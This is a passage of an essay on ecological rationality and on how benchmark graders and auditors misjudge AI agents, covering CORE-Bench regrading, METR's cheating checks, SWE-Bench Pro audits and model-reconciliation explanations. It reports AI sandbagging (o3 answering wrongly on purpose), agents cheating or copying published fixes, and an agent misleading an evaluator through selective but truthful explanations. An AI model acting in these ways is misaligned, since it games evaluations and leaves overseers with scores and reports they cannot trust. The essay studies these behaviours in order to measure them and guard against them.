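Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that inconsistent choices harm people. In 107 articles on intransitive choices, they found no one who had been repeatedly exploited. Of 1,036 articles on mismatches between choices and prices, only four tested whether people lost money. In one of these, the share of mismatches fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of losing trades. Arkes's team also asked roughly 1,000 colleagues for examples of harm and received ten studies, only one of which they thought deserved a closer look.

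In that study, people divided 7 euros among several predictions. On average they bet €1.99 that employment would rise by 5%, and €3.15 that it would rise by 5% while the economy grew by less than 2%. If every winning euro pays the same, a bettor who moves money from the second prediction to the first can't do worse and might do better, because the first comes true whenever the second does. The bets were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman had found similar behavior with real payoffs.

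Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people does not show that it is harmless. Few researchers had looked. The trading experiments also show that inconsistent people can lose money until they learn. Each loss in those experiments came immediately, whereas people who choose a bad pension may not find out for decades.

Arkes and colleagues' own discussion of the law includes an example of another possible harm. In one study, 27 legal professionals read realistic rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. When the evidence was given as probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, but only 32% did when it was given as numbers of people. The two descriptions were logically equivalent, so the verdict partly depended on the wording. This inconsistency would harm the defendant, so researchers looking for people who harm themselves could easily miss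 it.

Defenders of the ecological view can reply that anyone who calls inconsistency an error because it is harmful should show the harm. They can also cite evidence against such harm. Among 125 academics, mostly economists, the consistency of beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with accuracy. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and changed their preferences over time earned more on average. These are single studies, but they are enough to show that an evaluator can't assume an inconsistent strategy does worse.

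### Whether a good strategy can be inconsistent

The second claim is that a strategy that works well can produce inconsistent choices. Arkes and colleagues take an example from a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, in which an animal has to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy per period, and finding food gives it two. It can feed in three places:

| Place | Chance of food | Average energy gain per period | Predators |
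|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | None |
| B | 55% | 0.1 | Small risk |
| C | 75% | 0.5 | Small risk |

If the animal has between 15 and 38 units stored, out of a maximum of 40, its best strategy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This violates transitivity, even though the animal has the same reserves in each comparison.

This happens because the animal expects to have the same two options later. With A and C available, it can stay in the safe place for now, since C would restore its reserves quickly if they ran low. An animal that has only A and B must start building up reserves sooner, because B restores them only a fifth as fast.

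Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, object that this violation is "in the eye of the beholder". Feeding at A with C as a backup is a different option from feeding at A with B as a backup, so the animal's choices don't conflict once an observer describes the options fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that transitivity applies to preferences at one moment, whereas many supposed violations compare choices made at different times.

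The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest works the same way. The guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take an apple if there were two. An observer who considers only whether the guest takes an apple will find the choices inconsistent, but the guest sees a difference between taking an apple and taking the last one.

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's goals or values. This is a good reply to Boudry and colleagues because it means an evaluator can't identify an error from a rule and a list of choices alone. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Boudry and colleagues keep the rule and blame its misuse, while Arkes and colleagues deny that anyone can use it without first studying the situation. Both positions require an evaluator to find out what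 the options meant to the person choosing.

The Linda problem is a harder case. Gigerenzer argues that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible given the description", since otherwise the description would be pointless. When researchers ask how many people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, most participants respect the rule. However, the people who bet on employment and growth broke the same rule, and a different reading of "probable" is a less convincing explanation for a bet.

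### Whether anyone can be fully consistent

The third claim is that full consistency is often impossible. Suppose a person knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Comparing every pair of these 3,000 beliefs takes

$$\frac{3000 \times 2999}{2} = 4{,}498{,}500$$

checks. At one second each, Arkes and colleagues estimate that this would take more than six years of eight-hour days, but it actually comes to about 156 days.

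Checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency is harder than checking pairs. The beliefs that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl, and Carl is taller than Ann cannot all be true, but any two of them could be true together. A full check must therefore include larger groups of beliefs, and the number of groups doubles with each new belief. Arkes and colleagues also cite proofs that drawing correct conclusions from a network of uncertain beliefs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

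The usual objection is that a standard doesn't have to be a procedure people can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such a standard to arithmetic, where a few axioms determine which sums are correct, but no teacher would use them to improve a child's addition. A person who can't check all their beliefs may be blameless for holding two that contradict each other, but those two still can't both be true.

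A better version of the claim takes into account the effort of thinking. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, considered a bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory exactly, a person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Guessing would then be the better strategy. *Reconsidering the normative argument from bounded rationality* similarly concludes that the argument from limited minds is most promising as a special case of the argument that breaking the rules can be adaptive. The third claim then adds little to the second, except a reminder to include the effort of thinking when comparing strategies.

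### Why useful behavior can still be mistaken

Even if the three claims hold, they don't show that logic and probability theory are wrong. Boudry and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds robots for a distant planet and gives them simple rules that suit its conditions. The robots may do well without understanding statistics, but only because the engineer used statistics to choose the rules. Boudry and colleagues think natural selection played the engineer's role for many human heuristics.

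Ecological researchers also use the traditional rules when they suit the problem. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accuses other researchers of seeing systematic errors where there are only random ones, or none. But he treats Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, as the correct answer in medical diagnosis. Only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to think in numbers of patients instead of probabilities, 87% could. The 79% who failed at first were wrong by either school's standard.

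Boudry and colleagues add that an adaptive explanation does not excuse plainly irrational beliefs. Suppose a hiker believes that every wild mushroom is deadly. Avoiding them all is a sensible strategy for someone who can't tell them apart, but the belief is false. An evaluator should score the behavior high and the belief low.

Other critics say that being rational sometimes doesn't lead to success, so success can't be the test of rationality. If someone offered a prize for irrational behavior, irrational people would be richer but no more rational. Polonioli replies that bias researchers can't consistently take this position, since they justify their own rules by success.

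Polonioli, however, defends the ecological view only in part. He agrees that researchers should judge behavior by people's goals, and that those who apply formal rules mechanically may mistake good strategies for errors. But it is often hard to say what a person's goal is, or whether they have achieved it, while logic applies to almost any task. Judging people by their goals also doesn't make them look rational in general, because they often fail at those goals, for instance when they assess their own abilities or try to detect lies.

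Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, looked for evidence in differences between people. Apart from irrationality, an answer marked wrong could come from a momentary lapse, limited mental capacity, a wrong standard, or a different understanding of the question. If the standard were wrong, better reasoners would have no obvious reason to follow it more often.

On many tasks, more intelligent people are more likely to give the answers that the traditional standard recommends. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tests of rational thinking. This is some evidence for the traditional standard, but correlations of that size account for only 4% to 12% of the variation in performance. More intelligent people may also be better at guessing what kind of answer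 an experimenter wants. The correlations don't show whether the recommended answers would serve people better outside the laboratory.

### The charge that any behavior can be called rational

The most serious objection to the ecological view is that its defenders can choose the environment or the goal after seeing the behavior. With enough imagination, they could make any behavior look sensible this way, and no observation could prove them wrong.

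The proof mentioned earlier, that actions alone can't reveal a goal, shows how much freedom they have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$. An observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly looks for a pair that satisfies

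$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A planner that ignores the goal and always produces $\pi$ satisfies this for any $R$. Here are four explanations of the delivery robot that takes a detour around a closed bridge:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To deliver the parcel quickly | Takes the fastest open route |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what it does | Always chooses what it wants most |
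| To avoid doing what it does | Always chooses what it wants least |

All four predict the same action in every situation.

The third explanation can justify any behavior. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, which makes every agent perfectly rational. The fourth makes every agent perfectly irrational, so it can be used to fault any behavior. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to both schools. A researcher who marks the common answer about Linda as wrong has also assumed that people's goal was to answer a question about mathematical probability.

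Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that describes the robot's behavior needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the last three explanations, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity can't even separate the right goal from its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every goal as its reverse, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

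$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An agent that wants the parcel to arrive late, but chooses the plans that least serve its goal, behaves exactly like one that wants it to arrive early and plans well. The two explanations are about equally simple when written in any reasonable programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider the idea that many biases were the best available strategies in an ancestral environment. In theory, judging behavior by that environment could reclassify many errors as successes, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they reject.

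The proof does not rule out evidence other than behavior. The owner of a delivery robot can state its goal, and a map can show whether the bridge is closed. In psychology, goals are harder to establish. In one experiment, people chose between a more handsome partner and a more articulate one. People chose the handsome one more often when researchers added a third candidate who was less handsome than that one but equally articulate. Polonioli reports the defense that people want a choice they can easily justify to others. This is plausible, but it came after the finding. It would be more convincing if the shift became smaller when nobody else would learn of the choice.

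Researchers who study ecological rationality can also make claims that turn out to be false. They found that Germans who had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio all chose San Diego as the larger city, which was then correct. By the 2010 census San Antonio was larger, so choosing the city they recognized would have given the wrong answer. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, add that researchers in this tradition prefer to test heuristics on data they didn't use to build them. A heuristic that seems to work only because someone chose it after seeing the data would probably fail such a test.

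### Four conditions for defending an apparent error

Arkes and colleagues recommend identifying a person's goal, the strategies available and the environment, and then finding out which strategy works best. This procedure and the objections to it suggest four conditions that a defense should meet:

1. **The defender specifies the environment independently of the behavior.** The evidence for it has to come from somewhere else, such as a map or a measurement. The same applies to the goal, or the defender could say that the agent wanted to do whatever it did.
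2. **That environment is the one in which the evaluator judges the behavior.** The starlings' preference for early information may work in the wild, but that doesn't defend it in the cage.
3. **The strategy does better there than the recommended one.** It isn't enough that the strategy sometimes succeeds. The comparison should include the cost of thinking and use only information that the agent could have had.
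4. **The defense predicts something new.** It should lead to an observation that would be surprising if the behavior were simply a mistake.

Take-the-best can meet all four. Researchers measure the clues and outcomes, test the rule on new cases from the same environment, and compare its accuracy with that of more complex methods. Their theory also predicts that the rule should lose its advantage when there is plenty of data and little noise.

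A strategy may be sound even if its defense is inadequate, since the defender may lack evidence. But the evaluator then has no good reason to accept the defense.

Suppose the delivery robot waits two minutes before every junction, even when the road is clear. A 10-minute trip with six junctions then takes 22 minutes. An evaluator marks this as an error and recommends slowing down at each junction instead, which would add 30 seconds in total. The developer replies that the waiting is sensible because children might run into the road.

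The excuse fails the first condition because the developer has no record of children on the route and inferred their presence from the robot's caution. It also fails the second, because the robot works in a fenced industrial area. If the robot learned to wait from a simulation of streets near a school, that might explain the habit but wouldn't justify it here.

It fails the third condition even if there are children nearby. A child can run out just as easily after the robot has waited two minutes, whereas driving slowly through the junction would give it more time to stop.

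Finally, if the robot were waiting because of children, it should wait longer where it detects people and less where a fence blocks the way. In the logs, it waits two minutes at every junction. The developer could answer that the robot can't detect people or fences, but then we would expect the same behavior from a faulty timer.

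## How to tell whether the evaluator or the strategy is at fault

An evaluator who has rejected thousands of answers can't demand a full defense of each one, so it helps to know how likely a rejected answer is to be right. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that really are right. With FNR and FPR again standing for the rates of false rejection and false acceptance,

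$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{a \cdot \text{FNR}}{a \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-a)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

Suppose the evaluator rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Agent's accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 784 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 490 | 9% |
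| 80% | 80 | 196 | 29% |
| 95% | 95 | 49 | 66% |

The evaluator is equally reliable in every row, but a better agent produces fewer wrong answers for it to reject and more right answers for it to reject by mistake. Once the agent's accuracy passes about 91%, a rejected answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so recorded failures need more checking as the agent improves.

Anyone who knows the evaluator's error rates can calculate an agent's true accuracy, $a$, from its score. Here the score is $0.02 + 0.88a$, so a perfect agent would score only 90%, and an agent that scores 85.6% is right 95% of the time.

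The formula treats every task alike, but real errors cluster in broken tasks, which may reject every right answer, while good tasks reject almost none. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a 0% success rate over many attempts as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. That sign is weak on its own, because capable models also fail some sound tasks every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and many of those were presumably just too hard for it. There is more reason to suspect a task if better agents fail it more often than worse ones, as happened with some of the airline tasks.

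### The corrected score on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published papers using their code and data. In its hardest version, the agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes how one model's score on this version more than doubled within about a week.

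The benchmark's team reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using the team's own software to connect the model to tools. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. He also pointed out grading errors, and after the team checked answers by hand, the score was 95%.

Grading had nothing to do with the first increase. Kapoor is unsure what caused it, but suggests that the newer Claude models may be tuned for Claude Code, or that detailed instructions in the old setup helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in the old setup. The software between the model and the grader caused most of the trouble with Opus 4.5's first score, but someone who saw only that score might have blamed the model or the grader.

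The second increase came from mistaken rejections. The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard formula gives

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 4.97\, s.$$

If the three runs give 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the grader accepts anything from about 0.67 to 0.77. But if all three give exactly the same number, their standard deviation $s$ is 0 and the grader accepts only that number. The grader was therefore strictest on the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce, and would fail an agent whose computer rounded the last decimal place differently.

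Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online, which left two failures.

If we ignore the removed task, a true accuracy of 95% and a score of 78% mean that the grader rejected about 18% of right answers. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%. At the same rejection rate, only about 1 in 20 of their recorded failures would have been a grading error, which would have been easy to overlook. The rejection rate was probably lower then. Kapoor reports that Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by correct methods that the team hadn't expected, and weaker agents may rarely have done so.

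Correcting only some scores by hand makes them harder to compare. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a hand-checked score of 95.5% for Opus 4.5, but only an automatic score of 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5 in the same tool. Until someone checks Sonnet's failures too, it is fairer to compare the automatic scores, 78% for Opus and 62% for Sonnet.

### What logs can show

A score of 0 doesn't reveal why an agent failed. On web-browsing benchmarks, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) points out, an agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks a user's credit card number. Evaluators who want to know the reason have to read the log. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which logs showed that a score understated what a model could do, and sorted them into four categories:

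| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly, to avoid a penalty for doing too well |
| Barriers in the environment | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Grading errors | A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
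| Refusals counted as failures | Models abruptly ended a cybersecurity test or stopped engaging with it |

Only the grading errors are false rejections. In the other cases, the agent never gave a right answer, although it might have been able to. An evaluator can therefore regrade existing answers after fixing a scoring bug, but must rerun the agent after installing a missing package.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading logs. The first is to decide what the analysis should establish, because this determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can check every suspected case by hand, so their priority is to miss none. But someone who wants to correct a score must also avoid excusing real failures.

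The second is to make sure the log contains everything the judgment depends on. An auditor who hasn't seen all of an agent's instructions can't tell whether the agent broke the rules.

The third principle is to write down a procedure for classifying logs and test it against human judgments, preferably on logs not used to develop it. For the airline tasks, the procedure attributed a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, but failed because of a fault in the task or its answer key. If the policy was ambiguous, the agent got the benefit of the doubt.

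Finally, the evaluator should compare the classifications with the results. If a supposed cause of failure appears more often in successful runs than in failed ones, either the procedure or another part of the evaluation is wrong. Even if a factor is strongly correlated with failure, the evaluator can't show that it causes failure without changing it and rerunning the test.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

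OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro combined automatic and human checks. A filter first examined each task's instructions, tests, and attempted solutions from models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In one OpenAI review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests, look at neighboring files and study how models had failed. This helped them distinguish task descriptions that left out something essential from those whose gaps a programmer could fill by reading the surrounding code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision.

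In the other review, five software engineers judged each task. They had to form an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the automatic analysis. They then assigned a category and a severity, and passed on disagreements for further investigation. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers more often found several faults in the same task, which suggests the agents' lower count was more conservative.

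Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so their agreement is not evidence about the other 445. The filter must have passed at least 194 of the 480 tasks that Scale AI later repaired or removed. A filter that reads descriptions and tests could easily miss faults in the grading software.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) avoided this gap by asking people to review some logs that AI models had flagged and some that they hadn't. The models had scanned the logs of several benchmarks for four kinds of fault.

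Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 logs. People review 25 of the flagged logs and find a fault in 15, then review 25 of the unflagged logs and find a fault in one. Each flagged log in the sample represents 4 logs, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the scanner caught an estimated 60 faults and missed 36, a detection rate of about 63%. Without this weighting, it would appear to have caught 15 of 16. Mohl and colleagues weighted their results in this way.

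Scanners were poor at detecting unclear answer formats, the fault most likely to cause false rejections. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the affected logs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45%. Counting a flag from either model raised the detection rate to 61%, with 13% of the sound logs also flagged. The samples contained few real faults, so these rates are uncertain.

A modest sample can still rule out a high rate of faults. If 5% of logs are faulty and a reviewer notices a share $s$ of the faults, the chance of finding none in $n$ random logs is

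$$(1 - 0.05s)^n.$$

If 5% of logs contain a fault, the chance that a reviewer who notices 80% of faults will find none falls below 5% after about 75 logs. A scanner that detects half of the faults needs about 120 logs to reach the same level. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI could have learned a lot about its filter by having engineers review 75 of the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

### Why auditors should check successes too

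Hand-checking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, so the corrected score may be further from the truth than the original. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much this can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

METR's staff read many failed runs and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. They also looked for cheating. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of these as cheating. Together, the two checks give four possible estimates:

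| | All tasks | Without the seven problem tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | About 3 h 50 min | About 5 h 15 min |
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |

An auditor who checked only the failures would have raised the estimate from 3 h 50 min to 5 h 15 min. Both checks together lower it slightly, to 3 h 28 min, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. All four estimates lie within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min. METR still calls its removal of the seven tasks "a highly biased procedure", because it looked for them only among failed runs. Removing them also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, the same as for the newer model, so it hardly affected the comparison between the two.

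How evaluators score cheating has since become more important. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

CORE-Bench also has errors in both directions. Mohl and colleagues found that its grader rejected "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue", and that some tasks didn't specify how many digits to report. But in the easy and medium versions, agents could often read the answer in the code without reproducing anything. One task was to run three scripts and report the labels in the resulting chart. GPT-5.4 took the labels from the plotting script without running all three. Its answer was correct, but its strategy was unsound because it ignored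 the instructions.

Hiding the score from the auditor is one way to avoid favoring either kind of error. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at coding tasks without seeing which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's stored history.

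METR now looks for cheating in every evaluation, using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each flagged run. It also revises its tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on. The revision therefore addressed both false rejections and false acceptances.

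### When the auditor makes the same mistake

If five reviewers check the delivery robot's route against the same outdated map, they will all agree that the detour wasted time, but their agreement shows only that they read the map the same way.

Mohl and colleagues' scanners made mistakes of this kind. They reported missing Python packages in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing the packages is part of the task. They also flagged nearly every log from CVE-Bench, a benchmark about breaking into software, because the agents were looking for information that was supposed to be off limits, which is what the benchmark asks them to do. The scanners had the logs but no information about what the designers intended.

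AI auditors can also be too ready to blame the benchmark. On the 50 airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues compared two models, and Amazon's earlier audit, with their own manual review, which found 25 flawed tasks:

| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Flags the manual review confirmed | Share of the 25 flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

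GPT-5 flagged the benchmark as faulty on 12 tasks that the manual review had cleared, and Sonnet did so on 9. The published totals imply that both models flagged six or seven of the same tasks. If their mistakes were independent, the expected overlap would be about four. With so few tasks, this is only weak evidence of a shared misunderstanding, but it is a reason not to count two models' agreement as two separate confirmations.

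However, some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct. Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks that Amazon's auditors had flagged, including four that Kirgis and colleagues had cleared. Their manual review also started from flags that the models had produced, so the reviewers may have found some faults only because a model had pointed to them. That would make the models' detection rates look better than they are. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts.

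OpenAI's engineers gave their opinion before seeing the automatic analysis, which is a better safeguard. But they also saw the original fix, and someone who has just read it may find its details so obvious that they don't notice the description never mentions them.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using AI models to check evaluations only moves the problem, since someone would have to check those models too. They answer that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than doing a task with thousands of steps. This is convincing when the auditor is checking whether an agent ran a script, but less so when the auditor is judging whether an unusual solution was reasonable, which requires an accurate picture of the environment. If that picture is wrong, adding reviewers who share it won't help, but new evidence can. OpenAI's investigating agents could get such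 evidence by running the code, and the robot's reviewers could get it by looking at the bridge.

### Asking the agent to defend its answer

The agent may have information that the evaluator lacks, so an auditor might ask it why it chose an unusual strategy. But a model can also argue convincingly for a wrong answer. There is little direct evidence on how often this would mislead an auditor, but two results mentioned earlier are reasons for caution. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, language models misled human evaluators. AI auditors may be persuadable too, since some of the airline agents gave in to persistent customers far more often than others, although those customers were asking for exceptions to a policy rather than defending an answer.

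An auditor can reduce the risk by using the explanation only to decide what to check. Kirgis and colleagues required their AI judges to cite specific evidence from the log for each verdict, and an auditor could ask the same of an agent that defends its answer. If the delivery robot reports that the bridge is closed, the auditor can check that without judging how persuasive the robot is. The auditor has no good reason to change the score if the robot reports only that the detour seemed safer, because that leaves nothing to check.

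## Ways to correct or work around a mistaken evaluator

Developers who discover that an evaluator is wrong can correct its understanding of the task, have the agent do what the evaluator expects, or change what happens after a low score. A training algorithm can also account for a rater's false beliefs without changing them, as in the treasure grid and NumPy examples.

### Correcting the evaluator's picture

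Chakraborti and colleagues compute explanations by model reconciliation, which looks for the smallest set of corrections $E$ to the observer's model that makes the agent's plan $\pi$ the best one there:

$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}.$$

Their program first breaks both models down into single facts, such as what is true at the start and what each action requires, changes and costs. It then works outward from the observer's model:

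1. Find the best plan in the observer's model. If the agent's plan is equally good, stop.
2. Otherwise, change one fact to match the agent's model and check again. Do this for every fact on which the models differ.
3. If no single change is enough, try pairs, then larger sets, until the agent's plan is the best available.

The delivery robot only needs to tell the evaluator that the bridge is closed. The evaluator's estimate for the bridge route then rises from 4 minutes to 18, and the 10-minute detour becomes the best plan. If the evaluator is also wrong about the speed limit on some other street, the robot doesn't need to mention it.

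The search can be slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections, and ten differences between the models allow 1,024 sets. On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. Explanations for block stacking needed only two or three facts out of ten, but some delivery problems needed all five.

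The smallest explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more. Suppose someone learns that the Fetch robot must tuck in its arm before moving, so its plan makes sense. They later learn that it must also lower its torso, but not that tucking the arm does this automatically. The plan then seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues can also compute a longer explanation that no later correction will undo, which may suit an evaluator who will judge many plans.

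The method assumes that the program knows what the observer believes, and that the observer can work out the best plan from the corrected facts. The evaluator must also be able to use a correction. A human rater or a judge model can read that the bridge is closed, but a developer has to rewrite a test suite to account for the closure.

### How people responded to the explanations

In a later experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues asked 27 people to judge a simulated rescue robot's routes through a damaged building. Each participant saw 12 maps that could differ from the robot's, because rubble had blocked some passages and collapsed walls had opened others. They had to say whether each route was the best one or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also skip a map without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation,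 which consisted of corrections to their map.

According to the researchers, participants who asked for an explanation "overwhelmingly" answered correctly, and most said their trust in the robot had grown. On some maps, one type of explanation showed only that the route would work. Participants generally judged those cases correctly too, so they weren't just calling every route the best.

The researchers also asked 22 other people to explain routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Most of the 12 who had no length limit listed every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to be brief gave the smallest sufficient explanation, which is the kind the program searches for.

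But the robot in this study was never wrong. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, but didn't include any such routes. The study shows that people can use true corrections, but not whether they would notice false ones.

The program wouldn't detect errors in the agent's model either, because it only moves the observer's model toward the agent's and never checks the environment. If the bridge has reopened but the robot has an old map, the robot will convince an evaluator who was right that the bridge is still closed. The robot will then waste 6 minutes on every trip, and the evaluator will give it full marks.

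An agent could also mislead the evaluator deliberately. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the agent's own model, and point out that without this rule a planner could deceive people. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues discusses how an agent can use the same techniques to lie.

Even true corrections can mislead if the agent chooses which ones to give. Suppose there is also a 7-minute tunnel that the evaluator wrongly believes is shut, and the robot has learned to avoid tunnels. The robot truthfully reports that the bridge is closed but doesn't mention that the tunnel is open. The detour now looks like the best route to the evaluator, although it takes 3 minutes longer than the tunnel. The evaluator can check the report by looking at the bridge, but this won't reveal what the robot left out.

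### Doing what the evaluator expects

In explicable planning, the agent chooses a plan that works in its own model and is close to the plan the observer considers best. The delivery robot would try the bridge and take the detour only after reaching the barrier.

The trip then takes 18 minutes instead of 10, although the evaluator expects it to take 4, so the robot loses 8 real minutes to save 6 apparent ones. If it gives each apparent minute a weight $w$ relative to a real one, the weighted total is $10 + 10w$ for the detour and $18 + 4w$ for the bridge, so it tries the bridge when $w$ is above 4/3. Training that uses only the evaluator's scores gives real minutes no weight, so it always favors the bridge. Explicable planning can produce the same behavior, but the planner at least calculates how much real time the robot loses.

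An agent can also combine the two approaches. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the agent choose a plan and an explanation together by minimizing

$$|E| + \alpha\left(C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how many facts the agent is willing to explain to avoid one unit of extra cost. The plan must also be the best one in the observer's corrected model. For the robot, taking the detour and explaining one fact scores 1, and trying the bridge without an explanation scores $8\alpha$. The robot therefore explains itself if $\alpha$ is above 1/8.

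The rescue study included routes of both kinds and some compromises. These are the averages:

| Type of route | Facts to explain | Cost of route | Score to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | $2.5$ |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | $1 + 3\alpha$ |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 | $10.5\alpha$ |

On these figures, the compromise is best when $\alpha$ is between about 0.13 and 0.5. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of maps. But it suggests that explaining even one fact can save an agent from a very poor route.

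A robot's behavior can also serve as an explanation. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) lets a planner include explanations among its actions, and allows ordinary actions to change what the observer believes. An evaluator who watches the robot reach the barrier will understand later detours, so the robot spends the extra 8 minutes only once. The robot has to waste 8 minutes every time if the evaluator only compares planned routes with a map.

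Meeting the evaluator's expectations makes most sense when it requires little sacrifice, as when a model writes "1/2" because the checker would reject "0.5". Dan and colleagues often took this approach when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, such as the Mac scanner task, by telling the AI systems what the test required.

This approach can also protect against the agent's own mistakes. If the robot thinks that the bridge is closed with probability $q$, trying it takes an average of

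$$18q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 14q$$

minutes. That is less than the 10-minute detour when $q$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. A robot that doubts its map should therefore do what the evaluator expects, even if it cares only about real minutes.

An agent that meets expectations doesn't need to explain itself, so there is no risk of a self-serving explanation. But the evaluator also loses a reason to check the map, because the agent no longer does anything surprising. Participants in the rescue study still asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. It is unclear how many plans this figure is based on, because the researchers report 447 in total, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

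### Rechecking rejected answers

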